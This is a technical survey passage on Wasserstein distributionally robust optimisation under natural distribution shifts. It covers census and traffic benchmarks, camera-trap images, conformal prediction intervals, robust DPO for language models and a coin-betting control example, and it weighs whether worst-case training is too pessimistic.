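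A modeller who can't estimate the size of a future shift can still calculate how large a shift the model tolerates. Suppose the four-point classifier may have an error of at most 0.3. The opponent reaches this limit by moving all the mass at distance 0.1 to the boundary, which adds 0.025 to the $W_1$ distance from the sample, and a fifth of the mass at distance 0.2, which adds 0.01. The model therefore meets the requirement up to a $W_1$ radius of 0.035. Someone who knows the application may be able to judge whether that radius covers the changes likely after deployment.

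## How transport-based robustness performs on shifts met in practice

Robust training minimizes the worst-case loss over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball, many of which will never occur in deployment. Whether this helps in practice depends on how closely the shifts that do occur resemble the worst case.

### Which natural shifts fit in the ball

For an input $x$ with label $y$, covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, label shift changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x \mid y)$, and concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the density ratio between target and source depends only on $x$ under covariate shift and only on $y$ under label shift. In these two cases, a modeller can estimate the ratio and reweight the data without knowing how inputs and labels are related.

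A small example shows how a transport ball treats these shifts. Half of a clinic's patients test positive for a disease. The disease is present in 90% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative. Changing a test result has a transport cost of 1, and changing a label (ill or healthy) is either impossible or also has a cost of 1.

| Change | Share of ill patients afterwards | $W_1$, labels fixed | $W_1$, label change costs 1 |
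|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: 70% test positive | 66% | infinite | 0.36 |
| Label shift: 70% are ill | 70% | infinite | 0.36 |
| Concept shift: 70% of positives and 30% of negatives are ill | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concept shift: 30% of negatives are ill | 60% | infinite | 0.1 |

Fixing the labels keeps their frequencies constant, so the ball can contain only the third of the four changes, in which the inputs of ill and healthy patients can move in opposite directions. The ball excludes even ordinary covariate shift whenever the inputs predict the label. A finite penalty for changing a label, as in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026), allows the ball to contain all four.

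### Tabular data across places and years

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods on US census records and traffic data. To find out why a model loses accuracy, they compare source and target on inputs that are common in both. Let $\ell_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when labels follow $P$, and let $S$ be a distribution over the shared inputs. Then

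$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q - \ell_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

The middle term measures the effect of concept shift, and the other two measure the effect of different inputs. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
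|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

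Concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or years where the loss was more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause, and suggest that such shifts are rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

The DRO methods in this test only reweighted the training data, so none used a Wasserstein ball. They did well in three of the seven settings (Hawaii, Bogotá and the constructed age shift) and poorly in the other four. They ran on neural networks, while tree ensembles were competitive in six settings, so part of the difference in performance comes from the type of model. In an August 2025 revision of the study, which covers 45 methods on eight datasets, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the set of distributions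 or its radius.

Better data helped more. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for English proficiency to the income task, the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The variable did not help significantly in South Dakota, where language presumably matters less.

Hongseok Namkoong, a co-author of this study and of the penalised training method described earlier, reports in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on California does not match the real target states. Namkoong also trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback-Leibler ball. On the health-insurance task, accuracy rose in the worst of 50 states, but overall accuracy on the target states dropped a lot. This is evidence against divergence balls, but it bears only indirectly on Wasserstein balls, which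 allow different shifts.

Other tabular benchmarks leave the same gap. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) tested three kinds of DRO, all based on reweighting. *Wild-Tab* (2023) compared ten methods for handling unfamiliar data on regression tasks and found that ordinary training did about as well as the best of them. Newer models still do much worse on the worst subgroup than on average. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), XGBoost averages 72.9% over five datasets but 46.0% on the worst subgroup. TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables, reaches 73.6% and 47.5%.

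### Image benchmarks

Natural shifts in images can be severe. The iWildCam task is to identify animals in photographs from camera traps, including cameras at new locations. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), a network trained from scratch reached 93% accuracy on its training images. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29% on test images from familiar conditions and about 10% on those from unfamiliar conditions.

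The robust methods tested here mostly use Group DRO, which divides the data into groups and minimises the loss on the worst one. Its success depends on how the groups are defined. On images of cells, *Who Needs Labels?* reports a score of 52.5% with groups based on cell line and 42.3% with the finer grouping by laboratory plate, at the same setting of the algorithm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examined how risk varies across test environments in iWildCam and in a benchmark of molecules. The distribution of risk tended to have a heavier tail under Group DRO than under ordinary training, so the very high risks that Group DRO is meant to prevent were more common.

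These results provide little evidence about transport-based robustness. The image evidence for Wasserstein training comes mostly from artificial attacks, as in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier.

### Direct tests of Wasserstein balls

Few experiments compare Wasserstein DRO with ordinary training under shifts other than adversarial attacks, and the researchers who developed the methods ran most of them.

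In the simulations in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), Wasserstein DRO reduced the error by 9.7% when there was no shift. The reduction fell to 4.8% as the probability of a shift rose to 25%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points. Since the method helped most when there was no shift, it was probably correcting for the limited sample, much as ordinary regularisation does.

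*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) compares ordinary training with Wasserstein DRO and divergence-ball DRO in performative prediction, where people react to the deployed classifier. Ordinary training is more accurate than either kind of DRO when people do not react, but both kinds beat it at every sensitivity tested when they do. Wasserstein DRO does so for every multiplier tried. Part of this gain is specific to the setting, because the robust classifier leads people to move in ways that make the classes easier to separate.

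*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method for choosing where to run an experiment whose findings should apply to a wider population. The method minimises a worst-case $W_1$ distance. In a simulation, its average bias was 0.40 test-score points without a shift and 2.61 at the largest shift. An existing method did better without a shift and worse with one. But the simulation gave the robust method the correct shift parameter, which a real user would have to guess.

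*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses real census records with a shift in education. Its method extends Group DRO by allowing each group's distribution to vary by a limited Wasserstein distance.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| DRO without groups | | near 0 at every multiplier |
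| Group DRO | | 0.56 |
| Group DRO with Wasserstein allowance | 0.715 | 0.613 ± 0.061 |

Most of the improvement on the worst group comes from using groups. The transport allowance adds a further 0.05, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty.

### Prediction intervals

A modeller can allow for a shift by widening a model's prediction intervals instead of retraining it. Conformal prediction sets the half-width from scores on held-out data, such as absolute errors, using roughly their 90% quantile for 90% coverage. The coverage guarantee assumes that new data follow the same distribution as the held-out data. Reweighting can restore the guarantee when the density ratio is known, but not when new inputs fall where the source had no data.

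*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows all scores to move by up to $\varepsilon$ and a fraction $\rho$ of them to move any distance. As *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes in an application to safe planning, this is equivalent to shifting the scores first within a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and then within a total variation ball of radius $\rho$.

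The correction follows from a coupling. Let $R$ be an old score and $R'$ a new one, at most $\varepsilon$ apart except with probability $\rho$. For any threshold $q$,

$$\Pr(R' > q + \varepsilon) \le \Pr(R > q) + \rho.$$

To keep the miss rate at $\alpha$, the modeller takes the $1 - \alpha + \rho$ quantile of the old scores and adds $\varepsilon$. For 90% coverage with $\rho = 3\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is the 93% quantile plus 0.2. If $\rho$ reaches 10%, no finite interval works, because the scores that move freely could account for every permitted miss.

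A $W_1$ bound fits the same scheme. By Markov's inequality, a radius of $r$ gives $\rho = r/\varepsilon$, so $r = 0.006$ gives $\rho = 3\%$ in the example.

The basic guarantee averages over possible calibration samples, so coverage can be lower for an unlucky sample. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a stronger guarantee that holds for most individual calibration samples but requires a higher quantile. Both guarantees hold for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, and the modeller still has to judge how large these should be.

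### Preference training of language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses for which somebody has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with the margin

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response to the prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the other response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a scale. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. If later users have different preferences from the people who marked the pairs, the model may serve them badly.

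In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein or a Kullback-Leibler ball around the preference data. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one reward model, a network that scores responses, and evaluated them on different reward objectives. They report that both robust versions consistently outperformed DPO under this shift. The shift was between automatic scores, and shifts between real populations of users may be quite different. Their guarantee that the error in the learned parameters is of order $n^{-1/4}$ covers log-linear models, and training uses approximations to the worst-case loss.

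A single ball mixes changes in prompts with changes in preferences. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give each its own radius and add a third for the proportions of different user groups. Prompts move as vectors in an embedding space. For preferences, the opponent can reverse the label with probability at most $\rho$. We can work out the effect for a pair with a positive margin. Reversing the label raises the loss from $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ to $\log(1 + e^{m})$, a difference of exactly $m$, so the worst-case loss is

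$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho m.$$

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows. With $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is instead lowest at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the model gives the marked response a 90% chance of being better. Label smoothing, a standard remedy for noisy annotation, produces the same loss by assuming that 10% of labels are wrong.

Jian and Yang report results better than or competitive with DPO and earlier robust versions across several shifts. Their set keeps the response pairs for each prompt fixed, so it does not cover changes in the kind of responses users compare. As with Xu and colleagues, the evidence comes from the people who developed the method.

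### Control policies under altered dynamics

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that robust preference training resembles robust control, with shifted preference data in place of shifted dynamics. In control, the ball surrounds the distribution of the next state, as in the cart-pole experiments described earlier.

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game. A player sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and may bet that the next ten will give more heads, or fewer. A correct bet earns 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. The nominal model has fair coins, and the $W_1$ ball limits how far the distribution of the next count can shift. Hafsi and colleagues set the radius by hand and list the resulting policies. We can use these policies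 to calculate the average profit per round with biased coins, leaving out the first round.

| Radius | Bets after a count of | Fair coins | 70% heads | 80% heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything but 5 | 0.35 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0–2 or 8–10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 9 or 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robustness helps when the coins are biased, but with fair coins even the policy for the smallest ball gives up about 70% of the profit. Coins with 70% heads raise the number of heads by 2 on average, so this shift lies at a $W_1$ distance of exactly 2. Only the largest ball contains it, yet the policy for that ball never bets. The best policy under this shift has a radius of 0.5, a quarter of the actual distance.

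A small ball is enough here because the opponent shifts outcomes against each bet, which is much more harmful than a biased coin that pushes every count in the same direction. After a count of 3, a bet on more heads earns 0.66 on average with fair coins. In the last round, an opponent with a budget of 0.5 moves outcomes of 4 and 5 down to 3, just far enough to make the bet lose, and the average falls to −0.05. After a high count, the opponent moves outcomes up instead.

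Hafsi and colleagues also simulated 100,000 rounds across a range of biases and found the same trade-off. Their inventory example compares the values guaranteed by Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler balls, but it doesn't show which policy does better when demand changes.

### Is worst-case training too pessimistic?

Critics object that a worst case chosen to hurt the model is a poor forecast. The coin game and Namkoong's finding that worst-case distributions do not match real states both support this objection. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) attributes the problem to the DRO objective, which measures only the size of the worst loss and not whether another model could have avoided it.

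Suppose there are two models and the ball contains two distributions. Model A has a loss of 10 on the harder distribution and 1 on the easier one, while model B has losses of 9 and 5. DRO selects B, whose loss is 1 lower than A's on the harder distribution but 4 higher on the easier one. Regret is a model's loss minus the lowest loss possible on the same distribution. The largest regret is 1 for A and 4 for B, so minimising the worst-case regret selects A. Minimising regret instead of loss also weakens the protection at small radii. For smooth losses with a unique ordinary solution, DRO typically moves the solution in proportion to the radius, while regret optimisation moves it by much less.

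Defenders reply that the modeller has chosen the wrong cost or radius. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a larger radius covers more of the shift but adds a larger penalty. In the coin game, a radius of 0.5 or 1 is profitable under both biases, whereas a radius of 2 is useless. Liu and colleagues found that tuning the settings on target data instead of source data markedly improved DRO methods on the income task.

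The choice of cost also matters. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces the generic ball with a set built from the covariate and concept shifts expected in the task. In *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (2026), Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues learn the ground cost from observed movements of samples and report that the resulting transport plans are much more reliable. Namkoong tried a simple version of this idea, applying Wasserstein DRO to the shift from younger to older workers and letting only the variables that differ most between age groups move. Performance varied a lot with the variables selected, so tailoring the cost can either help or hurt.

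The reply is persuasive for the radius and the cost, but it requires knowledge of the target, which DRO was meant not to need. A modeller who has some target data can also use it directly. Liu and colleagues found that adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data worked better when the examples came from the groups most affected by the shift, mainly college graduates in business and educational jobs. Looking at those groups also led them to the missing language variable, and adding it removed about four fifths of the loss without any worst-case training.
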